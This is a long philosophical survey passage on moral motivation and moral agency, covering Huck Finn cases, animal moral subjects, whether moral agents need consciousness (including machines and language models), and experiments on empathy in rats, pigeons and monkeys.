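Critics reply that an agent who does the right thing without knowing it is right does so by luck. If Huck protects Jim out of attachment to a friend, the same attachment might have led him to hide a friend who had murdered someone. Paulina Sliwa's *Moral Worth and Moral Knowledge* therefore argues that an act has moral worth only if the agent is concerned to do what is right and knows that the act is right. Ron, Arpaly's extremist, also fails this test, because his true belief that he should spare Tamara rests on a falsehood and hardly counts as knowledge. His case is therefore not a counterexample to a view that requires knowledge as well as good intentions, and the remaining disagreement is about Huck.

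Zoë Johnson King defends a more general principle, that someone does a thing accidentally if she has no idea she is doing it. Holton, in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, answers with the example of riding a bicycle. To turn left without skidding, a rider first turns the handlebars briefly to the right, which makes the bicycle lean into the turn. Most cyclists do not know they do this, but they have learned to do it and do it reliably when they need to, so it is not an accident. If responding to another's need can be a skill of this kind, an agent can do it non-accidentally without knowing that it is right.

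Holton thinks Huck differs from the cyclist because Huck notices what he is doing and agonises over it. He calls the condition Arpaly attributes to Huck "moral blindsight", after patients who respond to things they say they cannot see. For a reading tour in 1895, Twain added a line in which Huck "couldn't seem to tell" whether he was doing right or wrong. Holton concludes that Huck is torn between two moral views and has no settled belief that helping Jim is wrong. Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, also disputes the lessons philosophers draw from the novel, partly because Huck goes along with Tom Sawyer's cruel games at Jim's expense in the last chapters.

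Arpaly has replied that her argument does not depend on reading Twain correctly. That is fair if the question is whether such a boy is conceivable, but Holton is asking whether real people are like this, and he gives two reasons to think few are. People like to think well of themselves, so someone acting for good reasons will usually notice those reasons. Sympathy also tends to produce moral belief directly, much as seeing a thing produces the belief that it is there. A person can resist the belief, but will then feel conflicted, as Huck does.

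Both reasons apply only to an agent that has moral beliefs and a good opinion of itself to protect. They suggest that moral motives and moral judgements usually occur together in adult humans, but they imply nothing about a creature that cannot make moral judgements. The Huck case has a similar limit, because Huck has the concepts of right and wrong and applies them constantly, though badly. At most, his case shows that the thought "this is right" need not be what moves an agent. It does not show that a creature with no such thoughts could be moved in the same way. Arpaly's Huck also perceives Jim as a person, which a rat may be unable to do.

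### Rowlands on moral subjects

Mark Rowlands uses a character who is closer to an animal in this respect. Myshkin, as Fitzpatrick describes him, is modelled on the prince in Dostoevsky's *The Idiot*. He feels what seems to be compassion, which leads him to relieve other people's suffering. But he can't examine these feelings, recognise them as reasons, or ask whether they are the right ones to have. Rowlands thinks Myshkin plainly acts for moral reasons, although nobody could fairly praise or blame him.

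To defend this verdict, Rowlands has to answer an argument that he finds in both Kantian and Aristotelian writers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as a chain from scrutiny to control, from control to normativity, and from normativity to morality:

1. An agent can control its motives only if it can scrutinise them.
2. Unless an agent can control a motive, it makes no sense to say that it should act on the motive or should resist it.
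3. A motive provides a moral reason only if it does make sense to say this.
4. So an agent that cannot scrutinise its motives never acts for moral reasons.

Rowlands disputes the first step, that scrutinising a motive gives an agent control over it. Suppose a man wants to shout at his son, notices the wish, and thinks that he should not act on it. This thought gives him control over the wish only if he also has control over the thought. If the thought simply occurs to him and pushes him one way while the wish pushes him the other, he has two forces at work in him where a dog has one, and it is unclear why that amounts to control. If he has to scrutinise the thought as well, he will need a further thought to do so, and the same problem arises for that one.

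The argument works against anyone who thinks that reflection explains where control ultimately comes from, but it is less effective against the modest claim that reflection helps. A man has to notice his anger before he can manage it by leaving the room or counting to ten. A defender of the chain could say that control consists in having such methods, without asking what controls their use. But control would then come in degrees, and some animals would have some of it. According to the encyclopedia, chimpanzees can inhibit their impulses and foresee many effects of what they do, so the chain would no longer separate humans from all other animals.

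Because Rowlands separates moral motives from responsibility, he can call someone a "moral subject" for bad conduct as well as good. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys in Merseyside murdered the toddler James Bulger. Their age counts against holding them fully responsible, but they admitted having planned to kill a child, and Rowlands considers their motives evil. The encyclopedia treats a chimpanzee called Duane in the same way. Duane tried to lead a female, Lola, away from the group. When she repeatedly failed to follow, he beat her and threw her from a tree, and she died. On Rowlands's view, Duane may have had a bad motive, but it would make no sense to blame him. Courts in medieval Europe tried animals for their misdeeds, and the apparent absurdity of this is one reason philosophers deny that animals are moral agents.

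Several recent critics doubt that motive and responsibility can be separated so neatly. They point to theories on which people are responsible for an act to the extent that it shows good or ill will towards others. If Duane acted from ill will, he may already meet that standard. Arpaly's account raises the same difficulty about praise. She holds that being praiseworthy just is doing right for the reasons that make it right. On her account, Myshkin deserves praise if he acts for those reasons, but Rowlands denies that he deserves it. Either one of them is wrong about Myshkin, or Rowlands means something weaker than Arpaly does by "acting for a reason".

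### Monsó on caught distress

Susana Monsó extends Rowlands's approach to emotional contagion, a simpler state than Myshkin's compassion. In the encyclopedia's example, a rat catches the distress of a drowning rat and saves it. On an internalist view, the rat's distress would have moral content only if the rat could reflect on it in the right way. Monsó takes the externalist view that content can depend on how a state is connected to the world. If the mechanism behind the rat's distress reliably responds to distress in others, the rat's distress is about the other rat's distress. If the mechanism also produces an urge to help, the rat helps because the other is in distress. Since that distress is bad, the rat is responding to something morally important. A philosopher can express the content of the rat's distress as "this creature's distress is bad", although the rat could not.

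In general, there is nothing odd about having a mental state without being able to describe what it is about. A monkey's fear at the sight of a snake is plausibly about danger, even if the monkey has no general idea of danger. Monsó's view also has a practical advantage. Fitzpatrick points out that if emotion caught from others can have moral content, the debate about animal morality no longer depends on researchers' dispute over how far animals can understand what others think and feel.

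The difficulty is that many things combine a reliable detector with a helpful response. A cradle with a built-in microphone could rock whenever the baby cries, and the rocking would usually relieve the baby's distress. Nobody thinks the cradle has a moral reason for rocking, so a defender of Monsó's view has to say what the rat has that the cradle lacks.

The rat differs from the cradle in having an emotion. Its distress bothers it and competes with its other wants, such as hunger, whereas nothing competes with the cradle's rocking. But the rat may still be acting only for its own relief, like the agent that wants quiet. This is possible even if its distress is about the other's distress, because a person who is upset about a beggar's misery can relieve that feeling by crossing the road.

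A second answer is that the cradle responds to a sound, while the rat responds to suffering. This would meet Arpaly's point about the shopkeeper, since his failing was in what he responded to, not in how reliably he responded. Yet the rat, too, detects suffering through squeals, smells and movements. Squeals usually come from a suffering rat, but that is not enough to show that the rat responds to the suffering rather than to the squeals, because the baby's cries also usually come from a distressed baby. The difference may instead lie in what the mechanism is for, if natural selection favoured it because it led animals to help relatives in trouble. But the cradle's designer also meant it to help babies in trouble.

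A better answer depends on how the other's condition guides what the agent does. A cradle that rocks at the sound of crying will rock for a recording in an empty nursery, do nothing for a miserable but silent baby, and keep rocking a baby that is crying because the rocking has made it sick. An agent that cared about the baby would, if it could tell what was going on, ignore the recording, attend to the silent baby and stop rocking the sick one. It would also try something else when its usual method failed, and would not be satisfied with getting out of earshot. An agent that does these things has the other's relief as its goal, and an observer can check for each of them separately.

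This answer makes the view more plausible but narrows it. Contagion and a fixed response to it would not be enough for a moral motive. The caught feeling would have to direct the animal's attention and effort to the other's condition. Some rats might meet this standard and others might not. Arpaly's remark about an atavistic mechanism fits the narrower version, because a fixed response to big eyes is much like the cradle's response to crying. A robot could also meet the standard if it relieved people's distress flexibly enough. Anyone who denies that such a robot is a moral subject must require something more, perhaps that it feels.

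### The intermediate view of Darwin and de Waal

Charles Darwin held that animals have part of what morality requires. He wrote in *The Descent of Man* (1871), in a passage Fitzpatrick quotes, that any animal with well-marked social instincts, including affection between parents and offspring, "would inevitably acquire a moral sense or conscience" once its mental powers approached those of humans. The instincts supply the motives, and the mental powers let the animal look back on its actions and motives and approve or disapprove of them. An ape that leaves a companion to a leopard may have felt an urge to stay and a stronger urge to run. If it could later compare the two and regret its choice, it would have the beginnings of a conscience by Darwin's standard.

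Frans de Waal considers himself an heir to Darwin, but he draws the line between humans and other animals in a different place. He credits other primates, especially apes, with sympathy, a willingness to help and a basic sense of fairness. He thinks they lack disinterested judgement, which is why he was reluctant to call a chimpanzee a moral being. An ape may protest when it gets a smaller share than its neighbour, but not when one stranger gets a smaller share than another. Apes improve relations among those around them, whereas humans openly teach that the community's interests come before the individual's. De Waal suggested that warfare helped bring this about, because larger groups fighting deadlier conflicts needed more internal harmony, and that language let people state the rules and pass them on.

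Some of this can be tested. Fitzpatrick cites reports that chimpanzees with no part in a quarrel protest loudly, and sometimes intervene, when another attacks an infant. If they react this way because they disapprove, de Waal has drawn the line in the wrong place. But they may only be alarmed, which would be compatible with his view. Researchers could look at whether the chimpanzees treat the attacker differently later, when the infant is safe and the group is calm.

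Korsgaard thinks that even talk of building blocks goes too far, because she takes the essence of morality to be normative self-government. De Waal replied that this is like climbing to the top of a tower and announcing that the rest of the building is irrelevant. Fitzpatrick argues that neither addresses the other's claim. De Waal claims that human morality evolved from capacities that other primates share, while Korsgaard's claim is about what the concept of morality involves. She can accept everything de Waal says about ancestry and still deny that the shared capacities are part of morality.

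### Fitzpatrick's case for smaller questions

Fitzpatrick generalises this diagnosis. He thinks two separate debates share one name. In one, Rowlands and Korsgaard ask whether an animal's states can have what Rowlands calls "normative grip", so that there is something the animal ought to do. Their answers depend on their theories of what makes anything right or obligatory, and Fitzpatrick finds something "fishy" in defining moral psychology to fit one's favourite theory of value. In the other, de Waal, Marc Bekoff and Jessica Pierce treat morality as a biological phenomenon and ask which species have it.

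Fitzpatrick considers this second debate largely terminological. Bekoff and Pierce count empathy and cooperation as moral because these help social animals live together. Joyce reserves the term "moral judgement" for creatures with the idea of desert. Both sides could agree that wolves have empathy and follow social norms but have no idea of desert, and then no discovery about wolves would settle which side is using "moral" correctly.

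Fitzpatrick compares the dispute over whether animals are moral to an old one about whether the alarm calls of vervet monkeys are a language. The answer depends on whether a language is any system of communication or must have complex grammar. Linguists can choose whichever definition suits their work, but neither is the word's real meaning. Fitzpatrick recommends that researchers stop asking whether animals are moral and study particular capacities, such as the kinds of concern for others that a species has or the way its members learn norms. Some philosophers worry that this would weaken arguments for treating animals well. Fitzpatrick replies that any such argument has to rest on what the animals can do and feel, whatever we call it.

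His proposal removes much of the confusion but not all of the philosophical disagreement. Rowlands's critics and defenders can stop using the word "moral" and still dispute whether a creature that cannot examine its motives acts for reasons. It is also an open question whether a feeling caught from another animal is about that animal's suffering or only about its squeals. Better observations would help with these questions but would not settle them, because they are partly philosophical.

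Applied to the agent at the lever, the proposal replaces the question "Is it moral?" with narrower claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

| Claim about the agent | Evidence that would support it | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| It catches the other's distress | Its own agitation rises and falls with the other's | Whether it wants to help or only to feel better |
| It wants the other's distress to end | It helps when it could easily escape the cries, and looks for a new method when the lever fails | Whether it thinks that helping is right |
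| It thinks that it ought to help | It helps when it feels nothing for the victim, and objects when others fail to help | Whether this thought is what moved it on a given occasion |

The second claim attributes a moral motive and the third a moral concept, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the other. Observers can often infer the concept from the motive when they are judging adults, because people who feel for someone usually also think they ought to help. If Holton is right that sympathy tends to produce moral belief, this inference is fairly reliable for adults. It misleads observers when they apply it to an agent whose sympathy may not produce moral beliefs.

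On Arpaly's reading, Huck could mislead an observer in two ways. Someone who watched him lie to the slave hunters would probably think he believes slavery is wrong, which he does not. Someone who only heard him call himself wicked for helping Jim might decide that he had no good motive at all. To avoid both mistakes, an observer would have to ask him what he thinks of slavery and, separately, find out what he would have done if Jim had been a stranger.

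## Whether a moral agent must have conscious experience

Suppose a machine works nights in a nursing home. It detects signs that residents are in pain, weighs one resident's relief against another's sleep, then adjusts a bed, fetches a nurse or waits. It ignores groans from a television, and when its usual method fails it tries another. By the standard drawn from Monsó's view, it has the residents' relief as its goal. But it feels nothing, so the residents' pain does not trouble it. Philosophers disagree about whether such a machine could act morally.

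The machine lacks phenomenal consciousness, the felt side of experience, such as the hurting of a toothache. Sentience is the narrower capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. A state is access conscious, by contrast, if its content is available to memory, reasoning and the control of action. The machine has access-conscious information about pain, and so does a philosophical zombie, an imaginary creature that matches a human being physically and in everything it does but has no experience.

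Feeling can exist without moral concepts, since a newborn baby feels pain but has no idea of right or wrong. The dispute is about the reverse case, an agent that has moral concepts but feels nothing.

### Moral zombies

In *Moral zombies*, Carissa Véliz (2021) imagines creatures that give to charity, protect the weak and betray their friends as people do, but never feel guilt, pity or joy. Véliz argues that such creatures could do good and harm, as hurricanes can, but could not be moral agents. She thinks algorithms are something like moral zombies, because they help to decide who gets a job or goes to jail but feel nothing.

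Véliz argues that to understand what it means to hurt someone, one has to know from experience what pain is like. It need not be the same pain, since someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. She also follows Hume in thinking that beliefs alone do not move anyone to act morally. People imagine what their acts might do to others, flinch or smile at the prospect, and act accordingly. Something that felt nothing could have a list of numerically weighted "values", but it would not value anything. A robot that carries a woman's groceries does so only because it is following an instruction, not because her arms ache. Véliz would presumably describe the nursing-home machine in the same way.

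Many of Véliz's examples cannot show that the lack of feeling is what matters. A self-driving car cannot decide to spend the day in the countryside, and software that helps low-quality colleges find vulnerable people to advertise to cannot object to the task. But these systems lack more than feeling. They also have no ability to consider whether their task is a good one. Véliz also says that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons. But people now often persuade a language model to drop a plan, and few of them conclude from this that it has feelings.

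The zombie is a cleaner case because it lacks only feeling. Véliz imagines a zombie that is standing on a woman's foot and moves when she tells it that this hurts. Véliz is more cautious here, and says only that it is unclear whether the zombie is responding to the woman's reason. It does respond to her complaint, and would have stayed put if she had not minded. But it may not grasp why her pain matters, and the disagreement is about whether a creature could grasp this without ever having felt anything.

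Véliz also mentions psychopaths, who can be highly intelligent and report what other people think is wrong, but feel no remorse. She cites evidence that the more pain they tolerate, the more callous they tend to be. This is suggestive, but psychopaths do feel pleasure and pain, so their failings are better evidence that moral emotions matter than that sentience does. She answers that sentience is necessary but not sufficient for moral agency, and that moral emotions depend on it.

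In *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, Himma (2009) argues that praise and punishment make sense only for beings that can have feelings such as pride and shame. Véliz adds the practical worry that people who blame an algorithm will fail to hold its designers responsible. That is a good reason to keep paying attention to the designers, but it is not evidence about whether the machine is a moral agent, since a hospital and its surgeon can both be at fault for the same operation.

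### Moral agency without feeling

Jen Semler, whose doctorate Véliz co-supervised, takes the opposite view. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, accepts that a moral agent needs access consciousness but denies that it needs phenomenal consciousness. She names four capacities that moral agency requires, and gives a reason for thinking that each can exist without feeling:

- Action requires beliefs, desires and intentions, and these need not feel like anything. A traveller who packs her passport for Zurich believes that Switzerland is a country, but there is nothing it is like to believe it.
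- Possessing moral concepts means being able to apply them correctly in sophisticated ways. An agent that had never felt pain could still know that those who feel it want it to stop, that causing it is bad, and how it affects what people do.
- Responsiveness to moral reasons means noticing morally relevant facts, counting them for or against an act, and changing one's decision when they change. Feelings help people to do this, but a description or a brain scan can also reveal that someone is in pain, and feelings sometimes lead people astray.
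- Moral understanding means being able to follow and give explanations of why an act is wrong, and to extend them to similar cases. These are abilities to reason.

Semler then describes a zombie that has harmed someone. It knows that it did wrong, can explain why, and offers to compensate the victim. She sees no reason to excuse it merely because it does not know what being harmed feels like.

Véliz could reply that an agent needs at least some acquaintance with pain. Semler argues that people's own experience contributes less to their moral understanding than they suppose. Someone who has been sad but never depressed may annoy a depressed friend by claiming to know what depression is like. And people understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, though they cannot imagine what its suffering is like. These examples show that moral understanding does not require a particular experience,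 but everyone in them has felt something. Semler admits this, and she calls her claim partly speculative because no known being has moral understanding without consciousness. She asks her opponents to explain what a minimum of experience would add.

Conscious experience might add knowledge of why pain is bad. If asked why it should get off the woman's foot, the zombie can say that people in pain want the pain to stop. If asked why that matters, it can only list more of pain's causes and effects, or repeat what people say about pain. But another zombie would show the same causes and effects if someone stood on its foot. An agent that knew pain only through its causes and effects would have no grounds of its own for thinking the woman's case worse than the second zombie's. It could take other people's word for the difference, as a colour-blind decorator can ask others which colours clash.

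The agent's understanding would then be second-hand at an important point, but it may still be enough to act on. A man who accepts on trust that a word hurts people from another group, and avoids it because it hurts them, seems to have a moral reason to do so. So Véliz has good grounds for saying that an agent without experience would understand less about harm, but weaker grounds for saying that it could not act morally.

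On motivation, Semler has the better argument. Even if Hume was right that beliefs need a desire to produce action, it does not follow that the desire must be felt. On a common account, a desire is whatever combines with a belief to cause action, and by that definition the nursing-home machine could want the residents to be comfortable. Semler also points out that if feelings were the only motive, people would always act for the sake of their own feelings, which most philosophers deny. Véliz can avoid that conclusion by saying that feelings show people what is at stake but are not what people aim at, but then she is relying again on the argument about understanding.

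As described, the machine meets only some of Semler's conditions. It notices pain and adjusts its behaviour, but it may have no concept of wrongness and be unable to explain why it should spare anyone pain. If engineers gave it these abilities, it could be responsible for its acts by her standard, even though it felt nothing. In her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), she argued that existing AI systems were not moral agents, because they lacked mental states and had little moral competence. She also thought a moral agent without consciousness would be unsuited to some roles in the moral community.

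### Morality as a threshold on observations

Two decades earlier, *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) had proposed an account of moral agency that doesn't refer to minds. On their account, one first chooses a "level of abstraction", a set of observable features under which to describe a system. At that level, the system is an agent if it changes state in response to a stimulus, can change state without one, and can change the rules by which its state changes. Morality is then a threshold on the chosen observations. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any violates it.

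For the nursing-home machine, the observations might be the residents' pain scores and the doses of painkiller it gives them. If it starts its rounds unprompted and revises its methods based on the results, it is an agent at this level, and a good one as long as no dose exceeds the safe limit. An engineer who describes the same machine by its complete program may find that the rules for revising its methods never change. At that level, it might not count as an agent. Floridi and Sanders accept this relativity and do not require a moral agent to be responsible for what it does. Véliz objects that calling something a moral agent implies that others can hold it responsible.

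The proposal is useful for checking whether software stays within limits without having to settle whether it is conscious. It is less useful for judging motives. If only prices are observed, Kant's shopkeeper, who charges fairly out of self-interest, counts as being as good as a man who is honest on principle. We could also observe what each man charges when he could cheat safely, but the proposal would use this only to judge whether his conduct stays within a limit, not as evidence of why he acts. The rule also treats honest mistakes harshly. A conscientious nurse who once misreads a label and gives too large a dose is evil at the level where only doses are observed.

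### Whether behaviour can show experience

An observer has to know whether an agent feels anything before calling its conduct moral if Véliz is right, but not if Semler is. Even if Semler is right, the observer may still need to know this to decide how to treat the agent. John Danaher's "ethical behaviourism", which he defends in *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle* (2019), is a theory of which beings deserve moral consideration, not of which beings act morally. A newborn baby deserves consideration but cannot act morally, and an agent without consciousness might act morally without deserving consideration.

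Danaher holds that if a robot consistently behaves roughly like a being with moral status, people should give it the same status. He allows that sentience may be what ultimately gives a being its status, but he argues that behaviour has to be sufficient grounds for believing in another's pain, because nobody can observe that pain directly. He counts brain activity as behaviour, because scientists learned which patterns go with pleasure by asking people in scanners what they felt. He accepts that behaviour can deceive, but holds that only further behaviour can expose the deception, as when a friend who limped into the office complaining of a sore leg is seen running and jumping the next day. On his view, people should also treat a philosophical zombie like anyone else, since they could never have enough evidence that it was one.

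Smids (2020), in *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism*, replies that attributing pain on the basis of behaviour requires an inference to the best explanation, in which one accepts the hypothesis that best accounts for the evidence. That evidence can include more than behaviour. When someone hits a dog and it yelps, shrinks away and later avoids him, the best explanation is that the blow hurt. A robot dog could do all of this, but Smids finds it far more plausible that engineers designed it to simulate a dog in pain than that it feels pain. Engineers know how to make a machine yelp but not how to make it feel pain, and adding pain would complicate the design without improving the performance. The robot also lacks the nerves and brain that enable a real dog to feel pain. Smids does not rule out that someone might one day build a robot that feels.

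Danaher had already answered some objections based on origins. A child whose parents designed it by genetic engineering would deserve the same status as any other child. If a woman learned that her husband of twenty years was a silicon-based alien, it would be cruel of her to stop caring how she treated him. These cases show that neither being designed nor being made of silicon should disqualify anyone from moral status. But Smids uses origins as evidence, not as a disqualification. In the first case the evidence favours the child, who has a human nervous system and whose cries nobody designed as an imitation.

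The husband's case is harder to judge. If his species evolved its own reactions to injury, pain might be a good explanation of them. But if he learned to wince by studying human beings in order to pass as one, his wincing is weaker evidence of pain than his wife had thought. She would learn more from how he reacts to an injury he never had a chance to study.

### Inherited behaviour and imitated behaviour

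Ancestry strengthens the case for pain in mammals in two ways. First, it raises the probability that a dog feels pain when hit, even before an observer hears it yelp. Dogs and humans inherited similar brains from a common ancestor, and in humans the processes that follow a blow lead to felt pain. If dogs felt none, something would have to explain the difference. Second, ancestry makes the yelp better evidence of pain, because the dog did not learn from people how a creature in pain behaves. If it felt no pain, there would be less reason to expect it to yelp, nurse its paw for days and avoid the man who hit it.

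Some of this evidence is better than the rest. People pull a hand off a hot stove before they feel the burn, so a flinch is weaker evidence of pain than days of nursing a wound. People have bred dogs for thousands of years and probably favoured those with appealing whines, so a wild animal's cries are slightly better evidence than a pet's. The argument is weaker for an octopus, whose last common ancestor with humans lived more than 500 million years ago. It is also a better argument for attributing pain to animals than for attributing pity or guilt, which may differ much more between species.

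A language model learns mainly by predicting the next word in human writing, in which people complain of pain, console each other and apologise. A well-trained model will therefore tell a user that his injury sounds awful whether or not the model feels anything, just as it can imitate moral reasoning. Suppose an observer gives even odds that the model feels sympathy, and expects those words with probability 0.9 if it does and 0.85 if it does not. Reading them raises the probability of sympathy only from 0.5 to about 0.51. If the corresponding figures for a dog's response to injury were 0.9 and 0.2, the probability that it felt pain would rise from 0.5 to about 0.82. These figures are invented, but training on human text does make sympathetic words likely even without feeling. Even odds are also a high starting point for a model, which has no inherited nervous system to make feeling more probable.

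A model's denials are also poor evidence that it feels nothing, because developers can train a model to deny having feelings whether or not it has them. A sceptic who cites such a denial relies on the same kind of evidence as a user who takes the model's sympathetic words as a sign of feeling.

Language models differ somewhat from the robot dog. Engineers decide when the dog yelps, but nobody writes a language model's sentences, and its developers often cannot explain how it produced them. Danaher noted that machine learning may produce robots with no clear connection to their makers' purposes. Saying that the developers designed the model to express sympathy is therefore too simple. But the model learned from people who expressed sympathy, and that explains its words well enough without supposing that it feels any. Children also learn to say "it hurts" from adults, but there is other evidence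 that they feel pain, since they cry long before they can say so and have the same kind of nervous system as the adults they learned from.

An experimenter could get better evidence from a model's words by removing all mention of feelings from its training text and seeing whether it still described them. This would be difficult, because people mention their feelings in so much of what they write. And a model that described no feelings might have them but lack the vocabulary.

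## Field reports and experiments on animals

Animals' helpful acts cannot be explained by training on human writing, as a language model's sympathetic words might be, but it is still hard to tell what motivates the animals. In August 1996 a three-year-old boy fell into the gorilla enclosure at Brookfield Zoo in Illinois. A female gorilla called Binti Jua cradled the unconscious child and kept the other gorillas away until zookeepers retrieved him. People called her heroic, and the American Legion gave her a medal. At Arnhem Zoo in the Netherlands, a chimpanzee called Krom tried and failed to take a water-filled tyre off a climbing frame. Her nephew Jakie took it down and placed it upright in front of her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frans de Waal thought that Jakie understood what Krom wanted and cared whether she got it.

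Both acts are examples of what de Waal (2003), in *Morality and the Social Instincts*, calls targeted helping, help that fits another's particular needs in a new situation. He thinks an animal can give such help only if it understands the other's predicament.

### What one report leaves open

Binti Jua may have acted out of concern for the boy or out of habit. She was a mother, used to carrying an infant, and her keepers had trained her to bring her baby to them. Jakie may have wanted the tyre for himself and lost interest once he had it. It would help to know, for instance, whether he would have fetched the tyre if Krom had ignored it.

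An observer who sees only the finished act also misses how the animal learned it. C. Lloyd Morgan, the British psychologist for whom Morgan's canon is named, had a dog called Tony who opened a gate by lifting the latch with the back of his head. Morgan knew that Tony had discovered this by accident and repeated it because it let him out, but a visitor might have thought that the dog understood latches. Wynne's *What are Animals?* reproduces a passage in which Morgan adds that he used a great many biscuits failing to teach Tony to use his muzzle instead.

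People also choose which acts to report, and few write down the times when an ape saw another in trouble and did nothing. George Romanes, who collected stories of animal intelligence in the 1880s, considered accepting them only from observers known to be competent, but decided against it because the most remarkable stories came from people nobody had heard of. Collecting more reports does not solve the problem of selective reporting. According to de Waal, Sanjida O'Connell sorted thousands of reports of primate empathy by type and found that chimpanzees often comforted others in distress, while monkeys showed a much narrower range of responses. The difference may be real, but observers may also be quicker to notice and record empathy in an animal that looks more like them.

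Details in a single report can count against a rival explanation. Kuni, a bonobo at Twycross Zoo in England, caught a starling and climbed to the top of the tallest tree with it. There she spread its wings with her hands and threw it towards the edge of the enclosure. It fell short, and she guarded it from a curious young bonobo. As de Waal points out, throwing another bonobo from a treetop would have been a terrible way to treat it, so Kuni wasn't repeating a routine for helping her own kind. She may still have been playing with the bird.

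Observers learn more when they record every case of a certain kind. In studies of consolation, de Waal and his colleagues watched what uninvolved chimpanzees did after hundreds of fights. Bystanders made friendly contact with victims more than with aggressors, and with victims of serious attacks more than those of mild ones. If fights just made chimpanzees more sociable, victims would not get this extra attention. But bystanders might want victims to feel better, or might only want them to stop screaming. Researchers using the same method found no consolation in macaques, although the Stanford Encyclopedia lists later reports of it in some monkeys, ravens, dogs and horses.

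### Morgan's canon and the charge of anthropodenial

Karin-D'Arcy (2005), in *The Modern Role of Morgan's Canon in Comparative Psychology*, complains that people often mistake Morgan's canon, published in 1894, for a rule to accept the simplest explanation. Morgan rejected that rule. He admitted that crediting an animal with a higher faculty may be simpler than tracing its behaviour to a complicated history of lower ones, but saw no reason why the simpler explanation had to be true. For example, it is simpler to suppose that Binti Jua wanted to save the boy than to suppose that motherhood and training together produced the same movements.

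Morgan based the canon on the evolution of higher faculties from lower ones. A species may have the lower faculty without the higher, so anyone who attributes the higher one needs evidence for it. In 1903 he added that the canon allows explanations that use a higher process if there is independent evidence that the animal has it. If other tests established that chimpanzees understand one another's goals, an observer could use this to interpret what Jakie did.

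Karin-D'Arcy illustrates the canon with a driver who moves off when a traffic light turns green. The driver may understand that the cross traffic has stopped, may be following a learned routine, or may have learned only that waiting leads to honking. The canon favours the most general mechanism until further tests exclude it. Most people would still assume that the driver knows what a green light means, because they have plenty of other evidence about drivers.

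The canon is harder to apply to motives than to problem-solving. Understanding a latch is clearly a more advanced ability than repeating a lucky movement. It is less clear that wanting another animal's distress to end is more advanced than wanting its company, since neither obviously requires more thought.

Anthropomorphism means attributing human mental traits to animals, and the word usually implies that doing so is a mistake. According to Wynne, the Victorian writer George Henry Lewes was the first to use the word in this way, in a discussion of whether molluscs can be said to see. Romanes defended the practice. He argued that if a dog's signs of affection are good evidence of affection, then an ant's signs of sympathy are evidence of something like sympathy. The only alternative, he said, was to refuse to think about the subject. Wynne replies that calling behaviour by a human name does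 not explain it.

Timberlake (2007), in *Anthropomorphism Revisited*, notes that people see intentions even in small coloured squares of light moving on a screen, so the fact that an animal strikes someone as kind is weak evidence that it is. He suggests that observers who attribute intentions and emotions to animals should at least count their false alarms and misses as well as their apparent successes. This would be useful where later behaviour can show whether the attribution was right. For a state such as sympathy, though, observers first need an agreed way to tell a success from a false alarm.

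De Waal thinks that fear of anthropomorphism has led scientists to attribute too little to animals, an error he calls anthropodenial. He argues that when closely related species behave alike, the mental processes involved are probably alike too. Otherwise, evolution must have produced different processes with similar results. Karin-D'Arcy replies that humans and apes have both specialised since their last common ancestor. She adds that if they do share a process, it may be older and more general than people suppose, in which case the humans are acting like apes. A person who pats a crying colleague on the shoulder, for example, may do so with less thought than she would later claim.

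Each side has tried to put the burden of proof on the other. Psychologists customarily start from the hypothesis that an animal lacks a trait and reject it only on good evidence. Andrews (2011), in *Beyond Anthropomorphism*, points out that when an experiment fails to provide such evidence, they can conclude only that they do not know whether the animal has the trait. She regards anthropodenial as a worse error than anthropomorphism because it discourages people from asking the question. That is a good reason to run an experiment, but it does not make the experiment more likely to find the trait. She quotes the philosopher Elliott Sober, who proposes giving neither side the benefit of the doubt until an observation favours one of them.

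Sober's proposal seems right, as long as it does not require people to start from even odds for every species. Common ancestry still makes concern more probable in a chimpanzee than in an ant.

### Going hungry while another suffers

In the 1950s the American psychologist Russell Church trained rats to press a lever for food and then exposed them to a neighbouring rat receiving electric shocks. According to the summary of *Emotional reactions of rats to the pain of others* (Church, 1959), the rats pressed less while the neighbour was in pain, but they soon got used to it and returned to their normal rate. Popular accounts make the stronger claim that the rats gave up food to spare another rat.

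Church then gave one group six brief shocks, each following 30 seconds of shock to the neighbour. Afterwards these rats pressed the lever far less whenever the neighbour showed pain, and the effect was still measurable ten days later. Rats whose shocks were unconnected with the neighbour's pain slowed less, and rats that had received no shocks did not show this drop. Church treated the slowing as a measure of anxiety.

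The rats had probably learned to take the neighbour's pain as a warning that they would be shocked too, and a rat that expects a shock will stop feeding whether or not it minds what happens to the other. A defender of rat sympathy could answer that a rat may need to know what a shock is like before it can feel for another. This would explain why even rats whose own shocks were unconnected with the neighbour's reacted somewhat, but the shocks might also have made them more nervous in general. The experiment shows that rats react to another's pain, at least if they have been shocked themselves, but it does not distinguish fear for oneself from concern for the neighbour.

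Watanabe and Ono (1986) found much the same in pigeons. At first, all their birds responded less for food while a neighbouring bird reacted to shocks. The effect weakened with repetition, and it became clear only in birds that had experienced shocks themselves.

Stanley Wechkin, Jules Masserman and their colleagues published more impressive experiments in 1964, in which rhesus monkeys went hungry rather than shock a companion. One monkey went five days without pulling the chain that delivered both its food and the shock, and another went twelve. De Waal calls this the most compelling evidence for empathy in monkeys, and adds that the monkeys were more reluctant to shock a companion they knew than a stranger.

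Because pulling the chain caused the shock, a monkey that refused did spare its companion, and it endured prolonged hunger to do so. This rules out indifference and any mild dislike that hunger would soon overcome. The effect of familiarity also suggests that the monkeys didn't merely dislike loud shrieks, since a stranger's shrieks are presumably as loud. But a familiar monkey's distress may simply be more upsetting to watch, so the monkey could still have refused in order to protect itself. The monkeys had no equivalent of the door in the lever example, such as a screen to block out the companion.

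### Lowering a squealing rat

Rice and Gainer (1962), in *"Altruism" in the Albino Rat*, asked whether a rat would act to relieve another's distress, whereas in the experiments with shocks an animal could spare another by doing nothing. They hung a rat from a hoist in an elastic harness, where it usually squealed and wriggled. If it did not, they prodded it with a sharp pencil until it did. A second rat in the next compartment could press a bar to lower the first rat to the floor.

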